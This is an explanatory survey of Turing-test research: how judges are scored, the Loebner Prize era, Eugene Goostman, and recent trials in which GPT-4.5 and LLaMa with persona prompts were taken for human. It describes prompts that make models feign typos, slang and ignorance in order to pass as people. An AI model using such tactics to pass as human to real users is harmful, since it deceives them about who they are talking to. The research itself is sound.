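# What human judges rely on when telling chatbots from people

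## How an imitation game works and how its judges are scored

An imitation game is a test in which a person exchanges typed messages with one or two hidden partners, then says whether each is a human or a machine. Most people know it as the Turing test, after the mathematician Alan Turing, who proposed it in 1950 as a substitute for the question of whether machines can think. Over the following decades, many programmers tried and failed to build a machine that would pass. But in several recent trials, judges took large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for human about as often as they did real people, or more often. Cameron Jones, a psychologist who has run many of these trials, says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that people who deal with strangers online should be far less sure that those strangers are human.

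Here, "judge" means whoever gives the verdict (many papers write "interrogator"), and "witness" means the hidden partner, human or machine. Most writing about the test concerns the machine, but Rathi, Bergen and Jones (2025) point out in *Judging the Judges* that it also tests the judge, since someone with a poor idea of how people or machines behave may fall for superficial tricks.

### Turing's game and Turing's forecast

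In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) first describes a game without a machine. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and has to work out from typewritten answers which is which. The man tries to make the interrogator answer wrongly, while the woman tries to help the interrogator, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth. She can write that she is the woman and that the interrogator should ignore the other player, but this doesn't help because the man can write the same.

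Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. The machine is therefore measured against the man's success at passing for a woman. If men fool the interrogator in 30% of games, a machine needs to do so in 30% of games to match them. Modern studies generally drop the first game, ask the judge which witness is human, and compare the result with the 50% expected by chance, which is a different standard and often a harder one to meet. *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. It ran 37 games with a machine and 37 with a man imitating a woman, so that it could use Turing's own benchmark.

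In his 1950 paper, Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. The figure was a guess about engineering progress rather than part of the test, and a modest one, since an interrogator who is right 70% of the time still does much better than chance. The organisers of a 2014 contest nevertheless used it as a pass mark when they announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed, which Temtsin and colleagues regard as a misreading. Many experimenters also still end the conversation after five minutes, although Turing set no time limit for the game.

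Turing was more cautious about the unrestricted game. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot quotes a 1952 BBC radio discussion in which he said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood a real chance if judges could ask anything they liked. This is compatible with his other forecast, which concerned a short conversation and an error rate of 30%.

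### One witness or two

In a two-party test, the judge talks to one witness and then says whether it is a human or a machine. Turing mentioned something close to this in 1950, when he compared the game without its second player to an oral examination. He returned to the idea in the 1952 broadcast *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*. In that version, a jury replaces the single interrogator and judges many times, sometimes facing a real man. The machine has to fool a "considerable proportion" of the jurors, but Turing didn't give a number.

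In a three-party test, the judge talks to one person and one machine and picks the human. Researchers usually think this form is harder for the machine, for two main reasons. First, the judge can compare the witnesses. A reply that would seem passable alone may look stilted next to a real person's reply to the same question, and the judge doesn't need a standard for how human a reply must seem. Second, the judge knows the base rate, because exactly half the witnesses in every game are machines. A judge who meets witnesses one at a time may have to guess that share, and a judge who expects few machines will mistake more of them for people. A general tendency to see witnesses as human also cannot decide a three-party game, because it benefits both witnesses equally. Temtsin and colleagues mention this as an additional advantage, but their first reason for preferring the three-party form is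 that Turing gave a benchmark for it and none for the one-witness game.

The advantage has limits. A machine in a three-party test only has to seem more human than the person it is paired with, which is easier when that person is a bored volunteer who types four words at a time. If the test lasts five minutes, the judge must also divide that time between two conversations.

### Pass rate, accuracy, sensitivity and bias

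The score that reaches the headlines is the pass rate, the share of games in which the judge calls the machine human (two-party) or picks it over the real person (three-party). Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. Both are easy to compute, and in a two-party test both are easy to misread. An invented example shows why. Suppose a judge holds 200 separate conversations, half of them with machines, and gives these verdicts:

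| Witness | Judge says "machine" | Judge says "human" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 machines | 60 | 40 |
| 100 people | 30 | 70 |

The machines' pass rate is 40% and the judge's accuracy is 65%. The table also shows two kinds of error. If the machine is crude, the 40 in the top row may be partly due to the ELIZA effect, the tendency to credit a simple program with human understanding, named after a rule-based chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. The 30 in the bottom row are cases of the confederate effect, the mistake of judging a real person to be a machine. The name comes from early contests, which called their human witnesses "confederates". The table's figures are invented but close to real ones. In the two-party games of Rathi and colleagues, students questioning a witness mistook 40% of the machines for people and 29% of the people for machines.

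To measure how well the judge tells people from machines, researchers use signal detection theory, which developed in the study of perception. They assume that each witness leaves the judge with an impression of machine-likeness. Some people seem mechanical and some machines seem warm, but if the judge has any ability to tell them apart, machines score higher on average. The judge says "machine" whenever the impression passes some threshold. The verdicts therefore depend both on how far apart the two groups of impressions are and on where the judge has set the threshold.

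Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give a formula for each. Write H for the share of machines that the judge calls "machine", and F for the share of people that the judge calls "machine". The function z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is

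d′ = z(H) − z(F) = z(0.60) − z(0.30) ≈ 0.25 − (−0.52) ≈ 0.78.

Zero would mean that the judge cannot tell machines from people at all. At 0.78 the averages of the two groups lie about three quarters of a standard deviation apart, so the groups overlap heavily. Response bias, the leaning towards one answer regardless of the evidence, is

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)] ≈ 0.14.

A positive value is a leaning towards "human", here a slight one. (Some authors leave out the minus sign, which reverses the reading.)

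A more trusting judge might say "machine" to only 20 of the 100 machines and 5 of the 100 people. The pass rate doubles to 80% and accuracy drops to 57.5%, but d′ is 0.80, practically the same as before. This judge can tell machines from people about as well as the first, but has a higher threshold for saying "machine". That difference alone is enough to turn a machine that mostly fails into one that mostly passes. A two-party pass rate therefore means little without knowing how often the same judges call real people human.

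A large experiment shows how much the choice of bias measure can matter. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) placed undisclosed AI agents in small online teams and afterwards asked 786 participants whether each teammate had been a person or an AI. Participants labelled 31.7% of the AI agents and 27.6% of the people as AI, which gives a d′ of 0.117, statistically no different from zero. The paper describes the leaning towards "human" as slight because an older bias measure, β, was 1.065, where 1 means no bias. But β also depends on sensitivity, and when sensitivity is close to zero, β stays close to 1 almost regardless of how strongly the judge leans. The same percentages give a c of about 0.54, which is a considerable leaning. Part of that comes from counting "not sure" answers as if they were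 not "AI" answers, but c is still about 0.37 when they are excluded.

The method assumes that both groups of impressions follow a normal curve with the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that these assumptions cannot be tested with yes-or-no verdicts alone and that the equal spread is often doubtful. It may well be doubtful for chatbots, since people probably differ from one another more than copies of one model running on one prompt do.

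In a three-party test, the judge sets no threshold and calls the more machine-like of two witnesses the machine. For the judge in the table, the machine seems more machine-like than the human by an average of 0.78. Both impressions vary, so the standard deviation of the gap between them is √2, or about 1.41, times that of either impression. The judge is right whenever the gap is positive. The probability of this is the area under the standard normal curve below 0.78/√2 ≈ 0.55, which is 71%. Changing only the format therefore raises the same judge's accuracy from 65% to 71% and lowers the machines' pass rate from 40% to 29%.

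To compare a three-party study with a two-party one, the d′ calculated from the three-party games has to be divided by √2. The judge picks the left-hand witness as the machine in 71% of the games in which the machine is on the left, and in 29% of those in which it is on the right. Putting these into the formula for d′ gives 1.10, which is higher than the value from single verdicts. Dividing by √2 gives 0.78, the same as for single verdicts. The comparison also assumes that the judge has no preference for left or right.

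Some researchers use other scores. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, a three-party test in Finnish, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) counted verdicts that the judge marked as uncertain as "undecided" and computed an identification ratio, which is right verdicts minus wrong ones, divided by all verdicts. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 as chance. Their 36 judges gave 17 right verdicts, 16 wrong and 3 undecided, a ratio of 0.03. The model passed because this result was not significantly different from chance, the criterion set in advance. That criterion is easier for a machine to meet when the sample is small. Given the spread of the scores, the 95% interval is roughly −0.30 to 0.36, and at the upper end judges would be right about two times in three.

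### Missing cues and misread cues

Even in a large and careful study, a d′ of zero has two possible explanations. The machine's messages may contain nothing that sets them apart from a person's, in which case no judge could succeed, or they may differ in ways that the judge overlooks or takes for evidence of the opposite. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) calls the first a failure of encoding and the second a failure of readout. Neither pass rates nor d′ can distinguish between them. Better judging can help only if the messages differ.

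In the mid-twentieth century, the psychologist Egon Brunswik compared judgement to looking through a lens. A judge can't directly see what they want to know, such as whether a witness is a machine, so they infer it from cues such as typos, reply speed, message length and failed jokes. Cue validity is how well a cue separates machines from people, and cue use is how strongly it sways the judge. A judge does well when the two match, relying on the cues that carry information and ignoring the rest.

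Psychologists who took up the model later turned it into an equation. In a simplified form it reads

achievement = G × R<sub>e</sub> × R<sub>s</sub>.

Achievement is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. R<sub>e</sub> is how well all the cues together predict the truth, R<sub>s</sub> is how consistently the judge applies a personal way of weighing them, and G is how closely that weighing agrees with the correct one. A judge with excellent cues (0.9), moderate consistency (0.6) and badly wrong ideas about what the cues mean (0.2) has an achievement of 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.2, or about 0.11. A judge with nearly worthless cues (0.15), good consistency (0.8) and nearly perfect ideas about what they mean (0.9) also scores about 0.11. Someone who saw only the verdicts could not tell which judge had poor cues and which had misread good ones.

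Zhao and colleagues measured the cues in the answers separately from how well judges used them. People and OpenAI's models answered questions about short stories involving lies, irony and misunderstandings, and more than 3,800 human judges saw one human and one machine answer at a time. A simple statistical model using features such as length, typos and punctuation distinguished human answers from GPT-4's with 98% accuracy and from GPT-5's with 92.5%. When the task was to pick the human answer, the human judges' d′ fell from 1.10 against GPT-4 to 0.27 against GPT-5. The cues weakened a little while the judges' performance dropped sharply, which suggests that the drop came mainly from how judges used the cues. However, the judges saw only written answers and could not ask their own questions.

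Yan and colleagues found the same mismatch in live conversation. The AI agents behaved differently enough from people for a computer to classify them very accurately, but participants judged by how fast, fluent or scripted the others seemed, which had little to do with who was human.

A judge who ignores a valid cue drifts towards a d′ of zero, while one who takes it as evidence for the wrong answer falls below zero, which is worse than chance. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to find the human answer, it relied heavily on length and favoured the longer answer, which was usually the machine's. Its d′ was −1.11.

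One classifier that can tell chatbots from people is enough to prove that cues exist, but a classifier that fails proves only that the features it used weren't helpful. Even when a classifier succeeds, an unaided person may have no way to match it, because the classifier has trained on hundreds of labelled examples and the person rarely learns whether a verdict was right.

Brunswik's picture leaves out that, in a conversation, the judge's own questions produce many of the cues. A dull question can get the same answer from a chatbot as from a person, leaving no usable cue where a better question would have produced one. One way to study this is to use displaced judges, who give a verdict after reading the transcript of a conversation someone else conducted. In the experiment by Rathi and colleagues, displaced judges were right 60% of the time, against 64% for the people who had asked the questions,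 a difference too small to rule out chance.

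## How judges told rule-based programs from people in the Loebner Prize era

Before large language models, most programs built to pass for a person used replies, or rules for assembling replies, that programmers had written by hand. These programs did not understand what a conversation was about, and computer experts quickly recognised how they failed. The first public contest deliberately recruited judges without that expertise, and half of them mistook the winning program for a person.

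### Keywords, templates and stock replies

ELIZA, which gave the "ELIZA effect" its name and is still a baseline in trials of language models, was a very simple program. Weizenbaum (1966) explains in *ELIZA* that it scans each message for keywords, each of which comes with templates. The largest version he had tried contained about 50 keywords. If someone types "It seems that you hate me", ELIZA finds "you" and tries a template that fits any sentence ending in "me" with "you" somewhere before it. The template splits the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". A rule then drops the opening words and puts "hate" into a stock phrase, which gives "What makes you think I hate you". The program would treat any other words in place of "hate" the same way, because it never uses their meaning.

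ELIZA ranks some keywords above others. In "I know everybody laughed at me", "everybody" outranks "I", so ELIZA asks whom the user has in mind. When it finds no keyword, it gives a stock remark such as "Please go on" or reuses something it has saved. In the published sample conversation, the user types the single word "Bullies", and ELIZA asks whether this has to do with the boyfriend who made the user come, a detail from the start of the conversation. The program had stored a phrase containing "my" and reused it because it found no keyword in "Bullies", though the reply looks like insight. The sample seems genuine. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) reports that the original code, found in Weizenbaum's archives, reproduced the conversation in all but two places.

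Weizenbaum made ELIZA play a psychotherapist because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a boat trip and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking. Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that Weizenbaum wanted a platform for studying how people interpret and misinterpret conversation, and never meant to invent the chatbot. But Weizenbaum acknowledged that one main objective in using ELIZA was to conceal its lack of understanding. He also named the test it would fail, which is to draw valid conclusions from what someone has told it. ELIZA can't do this because it discards almost everything the user types.

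Joseph Weintraub's PC Therapist, which won the Loebner Prize four times between 1991 and 1995, relied on similar tricks. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) includes transcripts that show how they failed. One judge complained that the program was being difficult and ended the sentence with "aren't you?". The program swapped the pronouns and replied "trying to make this difficult for you aren't i?". Another judge wrote a long sentence about the whimsy of poets, and the program repeated all of it with "How do you know" in front.

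Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that three programmers began developing in 2001, showed several signs of being a program other than repetition in the conversations that Warwick and Shah (2015) published in *Can machines think?*. When a judge claimed to live in "a prison of abstractions", it replied "Tell me more about Prison" and added that it liked learning about different places. It had recognised a phrase about where someone lives but missed its meaning. Asked where it was going after the test, it evaded the question by saying its plans were a secret. It told another judge that it liked the actor Jim Carrey, but when the judge asked for a favourite film, it answered that Carrey was a robot. All three judges nevertheless decided that Goostman was human, either missing these cues or explaining them away.

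### The 1991 contest

Hugh Loebner, a manufacturer of theatre equipment, founded the prize, and the first contest took place at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991. The organising committee believed that no program could pass as human in an unrestricted conversation, so it assigned each program and hidden human a single topic. Judges had to stay on that topic and talk as they would to another person, without "trickery or guile". The committee recruited the ten judges and the hidden humans through a newspaper advertisement and screened out people with expertise in computing. Equipment faults then removed two of the four humans, and the organisers cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven. Every judge therefore talked to six programs and two people.

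Judges ranked the eight witnesses from least to most human and drew a line where they thought the machines ended and the people began. They knew only that there were at least two of each. On average they ranked both people above all six programs, but some judges placed programs on the human side of the line. Shieber reports that five judges counted Weintraub's program as human, two counted a program that discussed relationship problems, and one counted a program posing as a seven-year-old. That makes eight errors in 60 verdicts on machines.

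Three judges also mistook a person, Cynthia Clay, for a machine. Her topic was Shakespeare, and at least one judge reasoned that no "human would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare". If these were the only errors about people, the judges' pooled d′ was roughly 2.1, which is good performance. Against Weintraub's program alone, it was only about 1.0.

The instructions may have caused some errors. With just two people left in the contest, a judge who put Clay among the machines had to call at least one program human to end up with two humans. Robert Epstein, who organised the contest, replied that this could have forced a mistake in only two cases, and that two judges had ignored the instruction anyway. He also counted two judges who took a person for a machine, while Shieber counted three. Even if both cases were forced, six of the eight errors about programs remain.

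Shieber attributes the win mainly to the program's topic, "whimsical conversation", which is more a style than a topic and excuses any reply. A program that is supposed to discuss wine gives itself away when it writes nonsense, but the same nonsense seems appropriate from a whimsical program, and any reply that happens to fit counts in its favour. Shieber calls this strategy "PARRY's finesse", after a program by the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby that imitated a paranoid patient. In a 1972 experiment, psychiatrists who read transcripts could not tell PARRY from real patients, probably because they expected such patients to be unresponsive and to change the subject. Weizenbaum parodied the result by proposing to simulate a patient who never responds, which would require only a typewriter.

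The ban on trickery also protected the programs. After the contest, Shieber, who had served as a referee, asked Weintraub how he would unmask his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later. Shieber pointed out that the rules forbade this, so Weintraub proposed asking the same question several times, which the rules also forbade.

### Shieber's criticism and Loebner's reply

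Shieber thought the contest was a mistake. In his view, a technology prize works when it has a clear purpose and sets a task just beyond current ability, as the Kremer Prize did for human-powered flight. He imagined an annual flying prize founded in 1492. Someone would win it with springs on his shoes, and because a year is too short to invent the wing, everyone else would build bigger springs. He argued that the Loebner contest likewise rewarded evasion and deliberate typing errors rather than progress in understanding language. In 1992 Weintraub won again with the same strategy, under the topic "men vs. women". Education Week (1993) reported that several judges had again mistaken a program for a person, although referees walked around the room to enforce the topics.

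Loebner answered in *Why a Loebner Prize* that his main purpose was to develop the Turing test itself, which people had discussed for decades without running. He wrote that a guaranteed annual prize gave entrants time to pursue long-term ideas and a reward along the way, and that the weakness of early winners would encourage others to enter. He added that serious work on the springs might have led people to understand stress and strain sooner, and would at least have made Mozart's coach journeys more comfortable.

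Many AI researchers remained hostile to the contest. Salon (2003) recounted that Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, offered a mock prize for getting it revoked. Loebner's reply does not really answer Shieber's objection that the contest rewarded tricks, but the objection matters less in a study of the judges. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who chaired the prize committee, told Shieber that researchers would learn little about AI from the contest for a long time but might learn something about social psychology. Shieber doubted even this, because nobody had designed the contest as a controlled experiment.

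### Open topics and paired conversations

From 1995 judges could talk about anything, and over the years the organisers changed the length and layout of the conversations several times.

| Contests | Topics | Time | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | one per witness | about 7 minutes each | one witness at a time |
| 2003 | open | 5 minutes each | one witness at a time |
| 2004–2007 | open | 20 minutes or more per pair | human and program |
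| 2008–2009 | open | 5 minutes per pair | both at once |
| 2010–2018 | open | 25 minutes per pair | both at once |

The organisers also controlled superficial cues. *Human-Computer Conversation*, an account of the 1997 winner, CONVERSE, mentions complex rules on typing speed that kept judges from identifying programs by their fast typing. Until 2017, judges saw the text appear one character at a time as a witness typed. Later they saw only finished messages.

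Once topics were unrestricted, programs needed another way to keep the conversation on subjects they could handle. CONVERSE was built to express strong opinions about Bill Clinton and the previous night's news. According to *Human-Computer Conversation*, it finished just ahead of an Australian entry that posed as a teenage castaway. Jason Hutchens, who won in 1996, described his approach in *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* (1997).

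Records of individual verdicts are patchy. At the 2003 contest, at the University of Surrey, judges scored each witness on a scale where 1.00 meant "definitely a machine". Judges 4 and 9 gave that score to one of the two hidden humans, a man, and judges 7 and 9 gave it to the other, a woman. When judges assess one witness at a time, the format doesn't prevent a suspicious judge from scoring both humans as machines, as judge 9 did.

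Five programs reached the 2008 Loebner Prize final at the University of Reading, where judges questioned a person and a program side by side. The winner, Elbot, fooled three of its twelve judges, while Eugene Goostman and Ultra Hal fooled one each. Will Pavia, a journalist from The Times, mistook both Elbot and Goostman for people, accounting for two of the five errors. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and two colleagues, who had served as judges, published a scathing evaluation that called the game an impossible challenge for all machines and some judges. Shah and Warwick (2010) objected in *Hidden interlocutor misidentification in practical Turing Tests* that Floridi's group had taken part in only nine of the 96 tests.

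No program won Loebner's larger prizes for being indistinguishable from a person. Nobody tested the same programs with comparable judges under both the old and new rules, so it is unclear whether the longer paired conversations were the reason. In 2019, the contest's final year, the public chatted with programs they knew were programs.

### Eugene Goostman

Goostman's programmers presented it as a 13-year-old boy from Odesa who has a guinea pig and writes English as a second language. One of them, Vladimir Veselov, explained that a boy of that age can plausibly know some things and not others. As with PARRY, the program's flaws fit its character, since such a boy might well have bad grammar, gaps in knowledge and a certain cheekiness. Experimenters now use persona prompts to give language models characters too.

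Goostman convinced 29% of its judges at Bletchley Park in 2012. In June 2014 it took part in a larger event at the Royal Society in London, where 30 judges each held five paired conversations of five minutes, one of them with Goostman. It scored 33%, and Kevin Warwick, the organiser, announced that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first time. Warwick and Shah defend the claim by arguing that the conversations were unrestricted and the score was above Turing's 30%. They consider their scoring strict because it excluded judges who identified Goostman correctly but misjudged or were unsure about the person beside it. Including those judges would have raised the score to 43%.

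The claim treats Turing's forecast as a pass mark and depends on generous scoring. Judges could mark a witness as "unsure", and the organisers counted these answers as successes for the machine. The verdicts that Warwick and Shah describe add up as follows.

| Verdict | On Goostman | On the person paired with it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 20 | 5 |
| Human | 6 | 23 |
| Unsure | 4 | 2 |

Only six of the 30 judges (20%) called Goostman human. Two of them called its human partner a machine, and the other four called both witnesses human, although the organisers had told them that every pair contained one machine. The three-party tests of recent years set a harder standard, because the judge has to pick the program over the real person, as the first two judges did here.

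Critics also pointed out that earlier programs had beaten 30%. PC Therapist fooled half its judges in 1991, and a version of the chatbot Cleverbot won 59% of 1,334 votes at an event in 2011. These comparisons are loose, since the 1991 judges had to stay on a topic and avoid tricks. The psychologist Gary Marcus argued more convincingly that Goostman's constant misdirection becomes obvious to anyone who knows how such programs work. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson demonstrated this by asking Goostman how many legs a camel has and later how many an ant has. It answered "Something between 2 and 4" both times.

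Goostman's persona probably helped. As Warwick and Shah (2016) note in *The Importance of a Human Viewpoint on Computer Natural Language Capabilities*, the organisers had warned judges that the hidden people might include children and non-native speakers of English. Of the six judges who called Goostman human, four marked it as a non-native speaker and two as a teenager. But in most of the ten conversations that counted as successes, it never properly explained who it was. Warwick and Shah give more weight to Goostman's habit of taking control by asking questions, and report that it often did worse when the judge dominated.

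The transcripts support their claim about the habit. Goostman asked where the judge was from in all ten conversations and about the judge's job in seven. Four times it used the same words, "I forgot to ask you where you are from". The stock phrase is easy to notice when reading the ten transcripts together, but each judge talked to the program only once. Many of the judges also made the program harder to detect by chatting about the weather, their journey or their weekend plans, because a canned reply to small talk doesn't look very different from a bored person's.

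### People taken for machines

Judges classified five of the 30 people paired with Goostman in 2014 as machines. In one published case, a woman had described her disappointing exam results. Warwick and Shah's only criticism of her side of the conversation is that it was a bit dull, whereas Goostman was rude and lively. A man who gave short, disjointed answers was also judged a machine. Another woman, asked how many left hands she had, wrote "The same as right hands" and asked the judge the same question. The judge called her a machine and gave her 20 out of 100 for human-like conversation. Warwick and Shah blame her joke, and say that judges have associated humour with machines before. But her reply also avoids giving a number and returns the question, which is how Goostman dealt with questions it couldn't answer.

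*Human misidentification in Turing tests* examines similar errors from the 2012 event. In one case from Warwick and Shah's *The Future of Human-Machine Communications*, a hidden human told the judge "I do not have a name" and claimed never to have been to Bletchley Park, where they both were. The judge reasonably concluded from these answers that the speaker was a machine. However, the organisers had asked the hidden humans not to reveal who they were, which may explain the answer about the name, the most mechanical line in the conversation.

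Warwick was a hidden human that day, and none of his six judges called him human. When one of them wrote "I'm good", Warwick made a joke about the Goods, a couple in the British television comedy *The Good Life*. The judge didn't know the programme and took him for a machine. An unfamiliar reference seems to have had the opposite effect on another judge in 2012, who met a program that mentioned a band called Dread the Fear. Warwick and Shah think this probably helped to convince the judge, who hadn't heard of the band, that the witness was human.

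Jokes were no more reliable. When one hidden human claimed to be the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo, the judge correctly decided that this was a person. A program answered a riddle by saying that it could see only "RGB values", the numbers computers use to store colours, then told a joke about a robot at the doctor's, and its judge was certain that it was human.

### Small panels and unrecorded cues

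Even 30 judges give only a loose estimate of how often a program passes as human. Ten successes in 30 are compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 51%, and Weintraub's five out of ten with a rate from about 24% to 76%. The difference between Goostman's scores in 2012 and 2014 amounts to roughly one judge's verdict.

The explanations are weaker still. Warwick and Shah concede that part of their analysis is guesswork about what the judges were thinking. In all ten of their Goostman transcripts, the judge failed to identify the program, and they didn't count the same features in the 20 conversations where judges succeeded. Goostman may have asked those judges where they were from just as often, in which case the question doesn't explain the failures. Their two papers also give conflicting accounts of whether judges could reread a conversation before deciding or lost sight of it when the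 time ran out.

To find out which cues sway judges, researchers would have needed to code every conversation in the same way, whatever the verdict, and ask judges for their reasons. They would also have needed programs that could follow the conversation. A judge who accepts "Prison" as the name of a place has missed an obvious error, but researchers can infer little from that about how the judge would do against a better program.

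## How often judges are right against large language models

Large language models can follow a conversation, so judges can no longer rely on the kind of mistake that gave away Goostman and its predecessors. A model bases each message on the conversation so far and on a prompt, a set of instructions that can include a character to play. In trials between 2023 and 2026, judges' accuracy against these models ranged from 23% to 97%.

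### Trials with one witness at a time

The largest trial by far was "Human or Not?", an online game that Jannai and colleagues at AI21 Labs launched in 2023. Players chatted with an anonymous partner for two minutes, then said whether it was a person or a bot. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 million people held over 10 million conversations in the first month. The bots had backstories, used slang, made deliberate mistakes and sometimes left mid-game. Players were right 68% of the time overall, 73% when the partner was a person and 60% when it was a bot. These figures imply that about six in ten partners were people, so a player who always answered "human" would have been right about 60% of the time.

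Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, point out several weaknesses in the game. Players had 20 seconds per message, which ruled out complicated questions. Each player was judge and witness at once, so they spent part of the two minutes trying to seem human. The game also had no simple program for comparison, so some of the bots' success may be due to careless players.

Jones and Bergen ran their own trial on a public website, where judges had five minutes with one witness. The machines were 45 combinations of a model, a prompt and a temperature setting, which controls how random the model's wording is. Jones and Bergen discarded 2,104 games in which the judge had met only machines in the last three games, because players said such runs made them expect another machine. That left 4,730 games. With the best prompt, GPT-4 passed in 49.7% of 855 games. With the worst,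 it passed in 6% of just 18 games, a small sample because the software gave more games to witnesses that were already doing well. Judges called real people human in 66% of games, ELIZA in 22% and the best version of the older GPT-3.5 in 20%.

Jones and Bergen (2024) ran a more controlled follow-up, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, with 500 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played only one game, so nobody could form expectations from earlier ones. GPT-4, using a slightly adapted version of the best prompt, passed in 54% of games and GPT-3.5 in 50%, compared with 22% for ELIZA and 67% for people. The published version, by Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025), has the same title and adds a trial with students, who judged GPT-4o to be human in 77% of games and real people to be human in 71%.

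Jones and Bergen concluded in 2024 that GPT-4 had passed the Turing test, because its pass rate did not differ significantly from 50%. Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, argues that 50% is the right target only when judges must choose between a person and a machine, and that the pass rate in a two-party test should be compared with the rate for people. GPT-4 failed by that standard, because judges called people human significantly more often than they did GPT-4, but GPT-4o met it. The d′ values calculated from the published percentages show the same pattern.

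| Machine | Machine called human | People called human | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots in "Human or Not?", 2023 | 40% | 73% | 0.87 |
| GPT-4 with the best prompt, 2023 | 50% | 66% | 0.42 |
| GPT-4, 2024 | 54% | 67% | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o, students, 2025 | 77% | 71% | −0.19 |
| ELIZA, 2024 | 22% | 67% | 1.21 |

### A person and a machine side by side

Most of the recent headlines came from a trial published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026. For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 psychology students at UC San Diego and 158 Prolific workers. Each person played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. Judges saw the two conversations side by side and had up to five minutes before picking the human. They never learned whether they were right. A typical conversation was eight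 messages long, and most judges spent at least part of it on small talk.

The machines were ELIZA, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. Jones and Bergen ran GPT-4.5 and LLaMa both with and without a persona prompt. The table gives the share of the 1,023 games in which judges picked each machine over the real person.

| Machine | Students | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
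| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Against GPT-4.5 with the persona, judges were right in only 27% of games, a d′ of about −0.9. They noticed cues but misread them. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that a machine that does this well is not strictly indistinguishable from people. Their explanation is that judges compare witnesses with their own idea of how humans and machines behave, and a machine can fit their idea of a human better than a real person does.

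LLaMa's result is less clear. Students picked it as the human in 49 of 108 games, which doesn't differ significantly from chance, but the 95% confidence interval is about 36% to 55%. At the lower end, judges would be right almost two-thirds of the time. Prolific workers picked LLaMa as the human significantly more often than they picked the people it faced.

Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen ran a further trial in which every game lasted exactly 15 minutes. The 205 participants, all from Prolific, completed 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 replaced it, with the same persona prompt. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of its games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. GPT-5's lead over the human witnesses was borderline statistically significant, and LLaMa's could easily be due to chance.

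### What the ELIZA comparison rules out

Judges who guess at random also produce a pass rate of 50%, so a machine could appear to pass because judges weren't paying attention. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check for this. ELIZA's pass rate in the five-minute games was 23%. Guesses are wrong half the time, so even if every judge who picked ELIZA as the human was guessing, at most 46% of judges guessed. If the same share guessed when they faced LLaMa with the persona, the others must still have picked it about 61% of the time to produce its overall 56%. Guessing cannot explain GPT-4.5's 73%, because it pulls a pass rate towards 50%.

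Both models with the persona did much better than ELIZA in both groups. This also counts against the ELIZA effect as a full explanation, because ELIZA would have done about as well as the language models if judges saw a person in any program that answered them.

Recognising ELIZA, a keyword program from the 1960s, shows only that judges can spot large differences between a program and a person. They may still miss small ones that a more careful judge would catch. The judges who mistook ELIZA for a person were not all naive, since some chose it because it seemed too rude for an AI.

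ELIZA is also useful for comparing trials, because the program stays nearly the same while language models change. On a common scale, judges' d′ against ELIZA was about 1.2 in both 2023 and 2024, about 1.0 in the five-minute games of 2026 and about 1.4 in the 15-minute games. Judges in the later trials therefore don't seem to have been much less attentive or skilled than earlier judges. Most of the change was in the machines and their prompts.

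### What the persona prompt does

The best prompt of 2023, which Jones and Bergen called "Dragon", describes a young, slightly sassy person who heard about the game on TikTok and is playing for fun. This person types quickly in lower case, makes spelling mistakes, swears now and then and never uses a full sentence when a word or two will do. The character knows little, is bad at maths and doesn't mind admitting it. The prompt includes instructions not to try very hard to convince the judge and not to overdo the slang and mistakes, especially at the start, when two strangers would still be reserved.

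The character in the 2026 trial was similar, an introverted 19-year-old who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen selected it after a preliminary study of five prompts and seven models. In the version without a persona, they still told the model that it was in a Turing test and that its goal was to convince the judge it was human. They also gave it the rules of the game, recent news and facts that the human players would know, such as their payment or the current psychology courses. The persona therefore added a way of behaving rather than knowledge of the situation, and roughly doubled GPT-4.5's pass rate, from 36% to 73%.

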